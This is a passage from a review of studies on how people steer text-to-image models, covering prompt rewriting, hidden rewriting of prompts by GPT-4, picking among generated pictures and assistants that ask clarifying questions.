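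ArtWhisperer produced similar results. Vodrahalli and Zou had 140 paid participants play the game and rate their own pictures from 1 to 10. The correlation between these ratings and the game's CLIP-based score was 0.579.

Agreement of this kind is probably good enough for comparing large groups of pictures, where random errors average out. Vafa and colleagues found that DreamSim and CLIP ranked their ten models in roughly the same order as human raters did. This level of agreement is less adequate for telling one user which of her two latest attempts is closer to the target. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. For example, a measure that gives little weight to the angle of a picture will do so in every comparison.

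### News headlines

Vafa and colleagues repeated their experiment on a smaller scale with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model first rewrote a news headline in a particular style. Participants then saw both headlines and had five attempts to get the model to produce the rewritten one. They could not use words that appeared only in the rewritten headline, so that they couldn't dictate it to the model.

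One original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night", and the target was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant asked for something like a scientific article with some scepticism, and the first result already contained the phrases "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". She kept adding instructions, but her fifth headline, "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", seems further from the target than her first.

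Across 118 targets and 62 participants, raters judged the last headline closer to the target than the first 47% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They would have been very satisfied with about 17% of the headlines.

The ban on words makes this experiment less like real use than the one with pictures, because someone who knows the exact headline she wants can type it herself. More often, she knows the tone or the facts but not the wording, and several headlines might do. Still, the experiment suggests that image models are not the only ones that are hard to steer, since these models only had to produce one line of text.

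### What people gain from a better model

Better models might make it easier to reproduce a picture, but people may also need to write different prompts to benefit from them. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2 or to one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which model they had. Each person was given one of 15 target pictures to reproduce and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who completed the task received $4, and the best-performing fifth received another $8. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

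The targets were business illustrations, graphic designs and photographs of architecture from stock-picture sites, so neither DALL-E model had made them. Some of the distance between an attempt and its target may therefore be due to limits on what the model could draw. Vafa and colleagues used a design that excludes this possibility.

The researchers had the model generate ten images from each prompt to reduce the effect of chance. They scored each prompt by the average CLIP similarity between its images and the target.

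People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest difference of 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and were more likely to build on their previous prompt. The extra words were apparently descriptive, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups.

The researchers ran every prompt from these two groups through both models to find out where the gain came from. The table gives the results relative to prompts written for DALL-E 2 and run on it.

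| | Drawn by DALL-E 2 | Drawn by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Giving the old prompts to the new model produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The rest came from replacing those prompts with ones people wrote while using DALL-E 3. Repeating the analysis with DreamSim gave shares of 54% and 45%.

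The estimate for the model is more precise than the estimate for the prompts, because it compares the same prompts on two models. The estimate for the prompts compares prompts by different people, who vary considerably in skill. The reported p-value for the gain from changed prompts, 0.024, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the true share of the improvement due to changed prompts could be well below or above half.

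The split also depends on the order of the two changes. If people change their prompts first, while still using DALL-E 2, they gain only 0.0020, which is not statistically significant, and the switch to DALL-E 3 then adds 0.0144. In that order, the prompts contribute 12% of the gain and the model 88%, because the longer prompts helped little until a model could follow them. "Half the gain comes from users" is therefore best understood as a statement about people who upgrade but keep their old prompts, and so get about half of what the new model could give them.

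The better model helped weaker participants more than stronger ones. The gain from changed prompts was not clearly related to skill, so it was apparently not limited to a few experts. People who said they rarely used generative AI tended to do better than frequent users, and frequent programmers tended to do worse. These are only correlations, and the volunteers may differ in other ways.

### Hidden rewriting

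The third group used DALL-E 3 in its default form. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt, usually adding detail, before it reached the image model. Participants never saw the rewritten text.

People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote without telling them scored only 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group, compared with 0.0164 for people whose prompts the system was supposed to leave alone. The hidden rewriting erased 58% of the better model's benefit (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). When Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

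The rewriting may have done more damage than the experiment measured, because the experiment compared heavy rewriting with light rewriting. The researchers could not switch the rewriting off, so for the other DALL-E 3 group they put a hidden instruction before each prompt telling GPT-4 to use the prompt as written. GPT-4 still changed 59% of those prompts. The changes were lighter, with an average similarity to the original text of 77 out of 100, against 44 in the default version.

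GPT-4's rewriting may also have made it harder for users to learn from mistakes. If a user types "white plate" and GPT-4 adds a floral border, she might blame her own wording and change it, and GPT-4 can then add something else.

In the blind rewriting by Vafa and colleagues, a language model's changes brought pictures closer to the target, but the researchers kept only the best of several rewrites. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, the participant got one rewrite for each prompt, whether it helped or not. The two results are compatible because a typical rewrite can make the picture worse even if one in five makes it better.

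Rewriting prompts did slightly better than leaving them alone when people had no picture to match. In the version published in 2026, Jahani and colleagues add an experiment in which people designed a logo for an imaginary organisation from a short description, bringing the total to 3,750 participants. In that experiment, the better model accounted for over 90% of the gain and changes to prompts for about 7%.

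That makes sense if many different logos are acceptable, because a border that GPT-4 adds may improve the logo, or at least be no worse than what the image model would have produced otherwise. But the border is an error if the user wants a particular picture that doesn't have one. A system that rewrites prompts therefore needs to estimate whether the user has a specific picture in mind, which may not be clear from a short prompt.

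### Do people learn from seeing their attempts?

Two studies suggest different answers about how much people learn from feedback, but the shares they report are of different things. Vafa and colleagues found that blind rewriting could achieve half of what people achieved, which suggests that people learn little from feedback. The results of Jahani and colleagues suggest that people learn a lot, since changed prompts improved results about as much as a better model did.

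The 52% is a share of the progress participants made between their first and best attempts. The half that Jahani and colleagues report is a share of the gap between two groups using different models, averaged over ten attempts. That gap was 0.19 standard deviations, of which the changed prompts accounted for about 0.09. People can respond to a better model by writing longer prompts and still make slow progress towards the target.

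Both studies also report the average DreamSim similarity at each attempt. In the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, it rose from 0.639 to 0.695 over five attempts with the eight models other than DALL-E, or by 0.014 per attempt. Jahani and colleagues estimate a rise of 0.0058 per attempt with DALL-E 3 and 0.0034 with DALL-E 2. So the participants in the Vafa experiment, who apparently learned little, actually improved faster. However, they used different models, had fewer attempts and worked on targets that the model could certainly draw.

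A steady average gain is also compatible with a success rate of only 62%. If the changes from first to fifth attempt follow a bell curve, 62% of them will be positive when the average change is about 0.3 standard deviations. The progress is real, but a bad seed or a bad edit can easily hide it for any one person. Vafa and colleagues compared single pictures, which include this luck, because a user gets single pictures. Jahani and colleagues used averages, which removed most of the luck.

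The two studies are therefore consistent. People's prompts improve as they go, but slowly, and much of the improvement in their best picture would have come from almost any sensible variation of the first prompt.

Participants also learned about the system itself. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, scores dipped at the second attempt because many people wrote as if the model remembered their first prompt. It did not, so a correction that referred back to the earlier picture was useless on its own. By the third attempt most people had realised this, and scores recovered.

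Jahani and colleagues also found that small edits to a prompt tended to work best after a good attempt. After a poor one, a moderate change did better than either a small edit or a completely new description. The participants chose their own edits, so this pattern might partly reflect differences between the people who made them. If it holds generally, the ArtWhisperer players who kept adjusting a poor first prompt were probably too cautious.

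Neither study measured whether practice on one picture makes a person better at the next. Jahani and colleagues gave each participant one target picture, and Vafa and colleagues gave each participant only two.

### Models since 2024

The image models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compares many current models, including GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0, but it covers picture editing, not how well people can reproduce a target picture.

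The figure of 60% dissatisfied is probably too high for these models. They follow prompts better, so a detail the user names should appear more often. Many can also edit an existing picture. In all four experiments, each prompt started a new drawing, so a participant who wanted to add a chip to the plate risked losing the window. With an editing model, she can ask to add only the chip, although the model may still change other parts of the picture.

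Kwon and colleagues found that newer models vary less from seed to seed, so luck may also matter less now. Picking the best of several attempts would then help less, and the result would depend more on the prompt.

Users of better image models still have to put what they want into words. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), people designed textures with Nano Banana, an image model Google released in 2025, so that it could be compared with a new tool. They praised the control it gave them when they could describe clearly what they wanted, and one said that it "expressed what was requested faithfully". But participants repeatedly named putting things into words as the main difficulty. They had no examples to start from, and some fell back on familiar ideas when they got stuck, because a prompt "can only express what is already in my head".

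## Experiments in which people choose among pictures instead of rewriting a prompt

A user who can't describe the picture she has in mind may still be able to pick the closest of several. In elicitation by choice, the system offers variations, the user picks one or more, and the system bases the next variations on her picks. After the first prompt, she relies more on recognizing what she wants than on recalling it.

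*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) describes an early system that shows the user two pictures at a time, asks which she prefers, and uses her answers to find better prompts. Later systems offer more pictures and differ mainly in how they choose which ones to show.

### Changing the noise

Vafa and colleagues had people choose among pictures after finding that people made little progress by rewriting prompts. In their method, image steering, a participant sees a target picture and types one prompt, which she can't change later. The model draws a first attempt. The system then makes two variations of it, and the participant picks one or keeps the picture she has. There are four rounds, and the picture she chooses in each is the starting point for the next.

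In principle the system could vary both the starting noise and the prompt's embedding, but the researchers found that it was enough to vary the noise. It mixes the noise behind the current picture with some fresh noise:

new noise = ((1 − s) × current noise + s × fresh noise) / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The number s sets the size of the change, and the division keeps the strength of the noise constant. The new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old at s = 0.1 and 0.71 at s = 0.5. At s = 1 the noise is entirely new. If the changes are too small, the pictures look too alike for the user to choose between them, and if they are too large, the new pictures lose what she liked.

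To find good sizes, the researchers ran 60,000 practice sessions with a simulated chooser that always chose the picture with the highest DreamSim similarity to the target. For each of the four rounds, a learning algorithm tried ten sizes from 0.1 to 1 and learned to favour those that led to the most improvement. The resulting policy doesn't need the target as an input, so it also works when only the user knows the target.

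The researchers then recruited 500 people to compare trained choices, untrained choices and ordinary prompt rewriting, with five attempts each. Some targets were everyday pictures and others were abstract tile patterns, which are harder to describe. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the target than the first, as measured by DreamSim.

| | Everyday pictures | Tile patterns |
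|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Choosing, untrained | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing, trained | 74.2% | 70.7% |

The average gain in similarity was also more than twice as large with trained choices as with text, at 0.053 against 0.025 for everyday pictures and 0.072 against 0.029 for tiles. The contribution of the training is less clear, because trained choices beat untrained ones on tiles by 3.9 percentage points, about the standard error of that difference.

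The comparison favours choosing, because people who chose saw nine pictures and could always keep their best so far, while people who rewrote their prompts saw five and had to accept the last. If the pictures differed only by luck, the best of nine would beat the first eight times out of nine, but the fifth would beat the first only half the time. In ordinary use, people who rewrite prompts can also save their best picture, so the advantage of choosing is probably smaller than in the table.

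DreamSim is another possible source of bias, because the researchers used it both to train the policy and to score the trial. The policy may have learned to make changes that DreamSim measures well, which may not be the ones people care about most.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, because they needed an open model whose noise they could alter. Kwon and colleagues found that newer models' images vary less from seed to seed, so the same method might now give users less variety to choose from.

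### Asking questions with pictures

A change of noise may alter the plate, the light and the camera angle all at once. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, instead have the user choose between pictures that illustrate different answers to a question. Their algorithm works like this:

1. A language model turns the user's prompt into a list of known features and their values.
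2. It suggests other features that might matter, and writes several guesses at the user's complete intent, all consistent with the list.
3. For each open feature, the system measures how much the guesses disagree and multiplies this by a weight for the feature's importance. It asks about the feature with the highest result.
4. An image model draws one picture for each possible answer, using the same seed and changing only the part of the prompt that concerns the feature.
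5. The system adds the user's answer to the list, and the language model makes new guesses.
6. When the user asks for a finished picture, the language model turns the list into a prompt suited to the image model.

In one example, a hiking enthusiast named Sarah types "an app icon for hiking". The system asks what the main visual element should be and shows her mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. She clicks on the mountain, and the system adds a line to the list and bases its next question partly on her choice. She can also choose "Other" and type an answer, or edit the list directly.

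Step 3 measures disagreement by entropy, the number of bits missing. Suppose the language model makes 20 guesses about Sarah's icon, and each of the four elements is the main one in five of them. The main element then has an entropy of 2 bits. If 18 of the guesses have a flat style and two have a three-dimensional one, style has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The system will ask about the main element first unless it rates style as more than four times as important.

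If all 20 guesses had a mountain, the system wouldn't ask, and Sarah would have to notice the mistake and correct the list herself.

Wen and colleagues first tested the method with language models playing the user, on 30 everyday cases and 29 professional design tasks. On the design tasks, the average DreamSim similarity to the reference pictures was 0.554 with the original prompts and 0.557 after a language model had rewritten them without asking anything. It rose to 0.611 when a language model asked questions of its own choosing, and to 0.621 with the full method. So most of the gain came from asking questions, and calculating which ones to ask added little. On the everyday cases, the full method scored 0.654, against 0.639 for the original prompts.

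The gains on the design tasks were largest where a short prompt leaves many details unspecified. Similarity rose by 22.7% for interiors but only 3.4% for famous buildings, perhaps because the model can already depict those accurately.

### People with their own goals

Wen and colleagues then recruited 128 people and assigned each a type of design, such as a poster, a logo or a dream interior. Each participant decided what the design should look like. Half used the visual questions and half wrote and rewrote prompts. Both groups had up to 15 minutes.

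Participants who answered questions reported 19.8% higher alignment between what they wanted and what they got. They averaged 21.8 on a questionnaire scored from 4 to 28, compared with 18.2 for the other group. Some items were more about the system than the picture, such as whether it helped people give the right instructions. A participant could therefore give a high score because she liked the process, even if the picture was no closer to what she had first imagined.

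People using the questions needed an average of 4.88 finished pictures to get a satisfactory one, compared with 8.06 for those writing prompts. But they also answered about 10.6 questions each, and every question came with several pictures. They did not report a significantly different workload, so answering the questions seems to have taken about as much effort as writing prompts.

Participants rated only 53% of the questions as useful, and a few wanted to skip questions or go back. About three quarters finished within 25 steps, while six of the 64 continued past step 30. Wen and colleagues suggest that these six had harder tasks or liked to explore. The log doesn't show whether they had a very exact picture in mind or hardly any picture.

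The questions seemed to help less frequent users of image generators more than frequent users, but the study was too small to establish that the benefit depended on experience. Among people who wrote prompts, frequent users gave an average score of 19.7 and the others 17.6. With the questions, both groups gave an average of just under 22.

### Picking favourites from a gallery

A user can also react to whole pictures instead of answering questions. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) describes a system that shows the user nine pictures per round, each generated from a different version of her prompt. She selects all the ones she likes. For the next nine pictures, the system keeps the prompts behind her selections and has a language model compare them with the rejected prompts to write new ones closer to her taste. It also combines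 and alters the selected prompts to explore further.

If she selects two pictures, for example, the next round has two old prompts, three adjusted ones and four experimental ones. When the adjusted prompts become too similar to those she selected, the experimental ones make bigger changes so that she doesn't end up with nine similar pictures. A final check restores any object from her original prompt that has been lost.

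One participant had to match a picture of a bird over a futuristic city and typed "a bird flying in a futuristic, cyberpunk city". The pictures in the first round kept the bird and the city but varied in style. The participant picked two of them, and the next round showed more realistic birds in flight. By the third round, one picture was close enough.

Sixteen people aged 24 to 28 used this system and three others twice each, once to match a target picture and once to pursue a goal of their own. On average, they were satisfied after fewer than four rounds with the gallery and more than six with PromptCharm, a tool that helps people edit prompts. Unlike the gallery, however, PromptCharm did not show nine pictures per round. The other two systems, which used written feedback and clarifying questions, took about as many rounds as the gallery but more of the user's time. Participants found the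 gallery less demanding but felt less able to express themselves with it.

Li and colleagues measured speed by how soon participants said they were satisfied, even when there was a target picture to match. On this measure, someone who accepts a rough match in round three scores better than someone who holds out for a closer one until round six. Participants rated their own performance as comparable or better with the gallery, but an independent comparison of their results with the target pictures would have been stronger evidence.

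### Working out what the user liked

A user who picks a picture doesn't say what she likes about it. She may want the blue plate but not the window. Search engines have long had a similar problem, and one solution is relevance feedback, in which the user marks results as relevant or not and the system adjusts her query.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Feedback in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, apply this to image generation. The user marks pictures as liked or disliked, and a vision-language model describes each picture using 28 features, including style, brightness and layout. For a value such as "realistic", the system computes an odds ratio:

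(liked with it × disliked without it) / (disliked with it × liked without it)

Suppose the user likes four pictures, three of them realistic, and dislikes four others, one of them realistic. The odds ratio is (3 × 3) / (1 × 1), or 9, so she probably prefers realistic pictures. If all eight were realistic, her reactions wouldn't show whether she prefers realism, so the system gives such a round no weight. For graded features such as brightness, it compares the average for the liked pictures with the average for the disliked ones.

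The system then draws the features of the next pictures at random, with the odds ratios as weights. A style with a ratio of 9 is nine times as likely to appear as one with a ratio of 1. Without this randomness, an early mistake could become permanent. In tests with ten rounds of feedback, the full system's inferred preferences matched 84% to 92% of the target's features, depending on the subject. A version that always used the current favourite value matched 63% to 72%.

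In those tests, a vision-language model instead of a person played the user and marked which pictures were closer to a target. The comparison system, which matched 48% to 58% of the features, received no feedback, so the result supports using feedback but doesn't show that likes work better than written corrections. The score measures whether the system inferred the right features, which an image model can still fail to draw.

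Choices may be most useful for the last details. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, start from a picture that already resembles the target and show four variations per round, for up to 50 rounds. The system shifts and bends the image model's internal features, and it allows for imperfect choices. If f is how much a picture satisfies the user, it assumes that she picks picture w out of four with probability

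exp(f_w) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + exp(f_3) + exp(f_4))

When the four pictures have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1, she picks the best one only 48% of the time, so one odd choice doesn't rule out a whole direction.

When people chose the pictures, the final ones had an average CLIP similarity of 0.936 to the target, slightly higher than the 0.925 reached when CLIP itself chose with direct access to the target. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that people switch between the overall scene and small details as needed. But the process took 50 rounds of four pictures, and few users would look at that many to get a picture of something as simple as a breakfast plate.

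### When the right option never appears

Choosing among pictures saves users from rewriting a prompt only if the options include something close to what they want. With Li and colleagues' gallery, participants were still unsatisfied after ten rounds in two of the 32 attempts. In one, a man wanted a picture of Jörmungandr, the giant serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't recall its name. He typed "a big creature that has a long, coiled body" and mentioned its teeth and eyes. The system showed him several kinds of fantasy creature, but never the right one.

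Users most need help with recall in this case, and choosing among pictures did not provide it. The system is designed for first prompts that name the main objects, and it varies only how those objects look. Picking the most snakelike monster might eventually have led to a serpent, but asking the user which myth the creature came from would probably have been quicker.

The other participant knew what to look for but wanted many features at once. Several pictures each had some of them, so the participant selected all of those pictures, hoping to combine the features. The pictures also had unwanted features, and the system had no way to identify which features the participant had chosen them for, though one sentence from the participant would have made this clear. Li and colleagues therefore suggest letting users read and edit the prompts as well as choose pictures.

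The system of Wen and colleagues already combines choosing pictures with direct editing, and about 13% of the actions in their study were direct edits to the list of features. People could also choose "Other" when no option fit, but they did so for only 4.6% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 people never did. The options may nearly always have covered what people wanted, or clicking on an acceptable picture may have been easier than typing the right answer, a possibility that Wen and colleagues also raise.

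### Whether the options change the goal

If people settle for acceptable options, their goals may drift towards whatever the system shows them. One participant in the study by Wen and colleagues said, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." Another began with a 21-word description of a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six finished pictures, the prompt had 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture.

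Wen and colleagues describe this as people discovering their preferences, which may be right, since many people don't know what they think of pastel murals until they see some. But the record would look the same if the participant had no view on murals and just took the most attractive picture on offer. The difference may not matter for a bedroom design, because she ends up with a room she likes. If she were trying to recover a room she remembered, the murals could be wrong, and a witness choosing among faces could make a much more serious mistake.

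None of these studies tested whether the options people saw shaped what they ended up with. Researchers could do so by giving people with the same initial idea different sets of options. If those who saw murals ended up with murals and the others didn't feel that murals were missing, the options must have shaped the result.

Changing goals are also a problem for the algorithms. Li and colleagues assume a fixed goal but acknowledge that users may develop a clearer or different one as they look at pictures. They suggest giving more weight to recent choices, but this would also give less weight to early choices that still reflect what the user wants.

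### Given targets and self-chosen goals

Drift of this kind is hard to detect in an experiment that gives participants a target. In the trial by Vafa and colleagues, participants could refer to the target, so an attractive picture that didn't match it was wrong. The trial can therefore show that choosing brought pictures closer to a target, at least by DreamSim's measure, but not what choosing does to someone whose idea is still vague.

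The study by Wen and colleagues has the opposite strength, because people worked on their own ideas. Those who answered visual questions rated the match with their intentions higher than those who wrote prompts. But nobody recorded the ideas beforehand in enough detail to check the final pictures against them. Asking participants to describe or sketch their idea first would help, although the sketch might itself make the idea firmer.

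Li and colleagues gave the same people both kinds of task. Two of the 16 attempts with self-chosen goals failed, and none of the 16 with a target picture did. Two failures are too few to show that one kind of task is harder, but at least the first would probably have gone better with a picture of the serpent on the screen. The participant could then have seen that it was a snake and typed that, even without knowing its name.

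## Assistants that ask questions before they draw

A question can bring up something that a set of pictures might never show, such as the myth a monster comes from. But an assistant could ask about almost anything, so it needs a way to decide what to ask. Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a design for this in December 2024, and later researchers have reused their method of testing it.

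### The belief graph

The assistant keeps its guesses about what the user wants in a record called a belief graph. A language model reads the prompt and lists the entities, attributes and relations that the picture might contain, with a probability for each. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, one graph put the chance of American cuisine at 9% and the chance of a fork, which the prompt didn't mention, at 35%.

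The language model also rates the importance of each item from 0 to 1. The breakfast should rate higher than the table, and its cuisine higher than its exact size. These ratings are the same for every user, so they would be wrong for our furniture catalogue, where the table matters more than the breakfast. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that using the same ratings for everyone is a simplification.

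In the proposed interface, the user can inspect and correct the graph, for example by moving a mug from on top of the table to under it. After each answer or correction, a language model adds the new information to the prompt and builds a new graph from the updated prompt.

The graph records the language model's estimates of what the user has in mind, which can differ from what the image model tends to draw. For example, it could give round and square cookies equal probability when the image model would almost always draw a round one.

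### Three ways to pick a question

Hahn and colleagues built three versions of the assistant. The first scores every open attribute and asks about the one with the highest score:

score = importance of the entity × importance of the attribute × probability that the entity appears × entropy of the attribute's possible values

Suppose breakfast is certain to appear and has an importance of 1. Its cuisine has an importance of 0.9, and four cuisines are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. The cuisine then scores 1 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the table has an importance of 0.5, its wood has an importance of 0.4, and oak and pine are equally likely (1 bit), the wood scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The material of a fork that probably won't appear would score even lower. The assistant therefore asks about the cuisine and offers a few likely answers.

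The second version gives the graph and the conversation to a language model, which writes the question. The third gives the model only the conversation and instructs it to ask short, direct questions about the picture's contents, layout and style.

To compare them, the researchers started from existing pictures with detailed captions. They gave the assistant a much shorter prompt and had a simulated user answer its questions from the full caption. After 15 questions, they scored how well the final picture matched that caption, from 0 to 1. The pictures came from two public collections, COCO and ImageInWords, and from DesignBench, a set of 30 artistic scenes the researchers put together.

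| | COCO | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Formula picks the question | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Language model reads the graph | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Language model reads only the conversation | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Hahn and colleagues report that asking questions at least doubled their assistants' score within five turns. The results after 15 turns support this for the two better versions on COCO and DesignBench, but on ImageInWords even the best version reached only 1.8 times the score without questions.

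The scores also overstate how closely the pictures matched the originals. The simulated user answered from the same caption that the researchers used for scoring, so a high score mainly shows that the assistant recovered the caption's contents. When the researchers compared the pictures directly with the originals, the best version raised similarity from 0.54 to 0.69 on DesignBench, but only from 0.52 to 0.59 on ImageInWords.

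The version that ignored the graph did best on nearly every measure. The formula sometimes chose a redundant question, such as whether there was a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. The second version relied too heavily on the importance ratings, which were sometimes wrong. Wen and colleagues did gain slightly by calculating which question to ask.

The third version also asked questions that were harder to answer, such as "What else is present in the image?" A simulated user with a full caption can answer this easily, but a person would have to recall the details herself, which the questions are supposed to spare her from doing.

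### What raters saw and what users expected

People took part in two other ways. In the first, raters ranked four pictures by how closely they matched the target. Three came from the different versions of the assistant, and the fourth was drawn from the short prompt without any questions. Three raters judged each of about 550 sets. Hahn and colleagues say that raters preferred the assistants' pictures in more than 80% of cases.

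That figure overstates the benefit of asking questions, because it compares one picture made without questions to the best of three made with them. If all four were equally good, one of the assistants would still win 75% of the time. On COCO, the difference is modest: raters put the best assistant's picture first in 29% of cases and the picture made without questions first in 17%. The evidence from DesignBench is much stronger, at 54% against 8%.

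The raters judged the results of conversations between two models, and no person answered the questions to get a picture of their own. The raters also checked about 8,000 questions per version and found problems in at most 14% of them, usually because the question was too long or would add nothing new.

The second group was 143 regular users of image generators, who filled in a survey. More than half said they were frequently or very frequently frustrated by having to revise prompts many times. After seeing a mock-up of the clarifying questions, 91% said the feature was likely to help their work (about 60%) or could help (31.5%). For the graph of entities, 88% gave one of these answers, and 53% thought it was likely to help.

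People in the survey liked the idea, which is a reason to build such a tool, but they were reacting to a mock-up and had not used one. The measured gains all come from simulated conversations, and the survey can't confirm them.

### Learning to ask by recovering hidden details

Hahn and colleagues told existing language models how to ask questions. In October 2026, M R and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for what its questions brought out. They needed many requests with known gaps, and made them from detailed descriptions that people had written for photographs:

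1. A language model splits a description into single facts. It gives each fact an importance weight and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
2. The researchers hide between 1 and 15 of the facts, chosen at random but with a preference for important ones.
3. A language model writes a short request that contains all the other facts.
4. The assistant reads the request and asks questions, which a simulated user answers from the full description.
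5. The assistant writes a description for the image model, and a judge, also a language model, checks it for each hidden fact.

The simulated user never volunteers anything. It is supposed to answer only the most relevant part of a question that covers several specific things, and if a question is completely open, it tells the assistant to ask about one specific thing. This should stop the assistant from getting everything by asking the user to "describe the picture".

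The reward is the recovered utility, the weighted share of the hidden facts that appear in the assistant's description:

recovered utility = (sum of w × c over the hidden facts) / (sum of w over the hidden facts)

Here w is a fact's weight, and c is 1 if the description contains the fact and 0 if it doesn't.

One request asked for a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It left out eight facts:

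| Hidden fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 |
| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 |
| The sign has a black outline | 0.7 |
| The sky is blue | 0.7 |
| The light pole extends to the left | 0.7 |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 |
| The birds sit apart | 0.6 |
| There is a tree | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 5.4. Suppose the assistant finds out about the horse and buggy, their direction and the outline, and its description also mentions a blue sky. It recovers 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 3.0, so the recovered utility is 3.0/5.4, or 56%. With equal weights, as in the training and the main results, the same four facts out of eight would give 50%.

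The assistant gets credit for a blue sky even if it never asked about the sky, because blue is a good guess for a daytime picture. To keep such guesses from driving the training, M R and colleagues had the assistant try each request 32 times and compared each try's score with the average of the 32. A detail that the assistant guesses every time raises the average too, so it gives no try an advantage. When a question brings out more than usual, that try scores above the average, and training makes similar questions more likely.

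### What the training changed

The researchers tested the assistant on 78 new requests and allowed it one question for each hidden fact. The simulated user answered every question.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Without questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| With questions | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The first row shows that training did not help the model recover more facts when it asked no questions, so the gain in the second row must depend on the conversation. All the descriptions came from one collection, but if the model had only learned what such photographs usually show and filled the gaps with better guesses, it would have recovered more facts without asking anything, too. Questions added 13 percentage points for the untrained model and about 65 for the trained one.

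The trained model did learn to ask for more at once. Its questions were over 20 words longer, and it got longer answers. In an audit, 31% of those answers contained two or more hidden facts, although the simulated user was supposed to give one at a time. The simulated user rarely volunteered anything, but in 81% of cases the assistant had asked about the general topic of a fact rather than the fact itself.

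When M R and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions and the length of questions, answers and final descriptions, the advantage of training fell from 50.6 to 27.7 points. That adjustment may remove too much, since a good question should get a longer answer. Still, some of the gain probably came from asking about topics broad enough to draw out several facts but narrow enough for the simulated user to accept.

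### The same assistant with 76 people

The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 participants completed 456 rounds, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt and answered up to 15 questions, though they could stop whenever they liked. An image model then drew one picture from the assistant's description. Participants knew that a bonus depended on how well the pictures matched the photographs.

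| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Duration in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one drawn from the participant's first prompt. With the trained model, people answered fewer questions and got nearly twice the improvement. After adjustment for the photograph and the number of questions, the trained model's advantage in picture similarity was 0.0141 (95% confidence interval 0.0045 to 0.0237), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

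The gain with people is also very small. Without the adjustment for the number of questions, training raised the score for the pictures by about 0.007 with people and 0.053 with simulated users. It raised the similarity between the assistant's description and the full reference description by 0.017 with people and 0.171 with simulated users. The gain with people was therefore roughly a seventh of the gain with simulated users for pictures and a tenth for text.

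People had less to gain from questions because their first prompts were already detailed. They also answered only about three questions, while the simulated user answered more than eight on average. Neither reason means that the assistant failed, but real users won't see the same jump from 28% to 78%.

It is unclear whether people would notice an improvement of 0.007, because a neural network computed all the similarity scores and the study didn't ask participants how satisfied they were. On one measure that compared text directly with the photograph, the assistant's final description scored slightly worse than the participant's own prompt, even with the trained model. M R and colleagues suggest that the length and detail of a description may affect this measure.

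Participants answered two fewer questions, which accounts for nearly all of the 94 seconds saved. Each extra answer added about 46 seconds, and the two models took practically the same time for the same number of questions. The faster rounds weren't necessarily easier, though, because participants had more to read and write in total.

The untrained model asked more yes-or-no questions, such as "Are the castles and purple lions part of the flag's design?" The trained model asked more open-ended questions, such as "What specific elements should be included?" People answered the yes-or-no questions with fragments such as "Brown table" and the open-ended ones with full sentences. Full sentences convey more, so it is not surprising that the trained model got better results from fewer answers.

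But broad questions suit people who have the photograph in front of them. Someone with only a mental picture might find the castle question much easier to answer. A repeat of the study could hide the photograph after a minute to test whether the trained model keeps its advantage.

### Looking at a draft before asking

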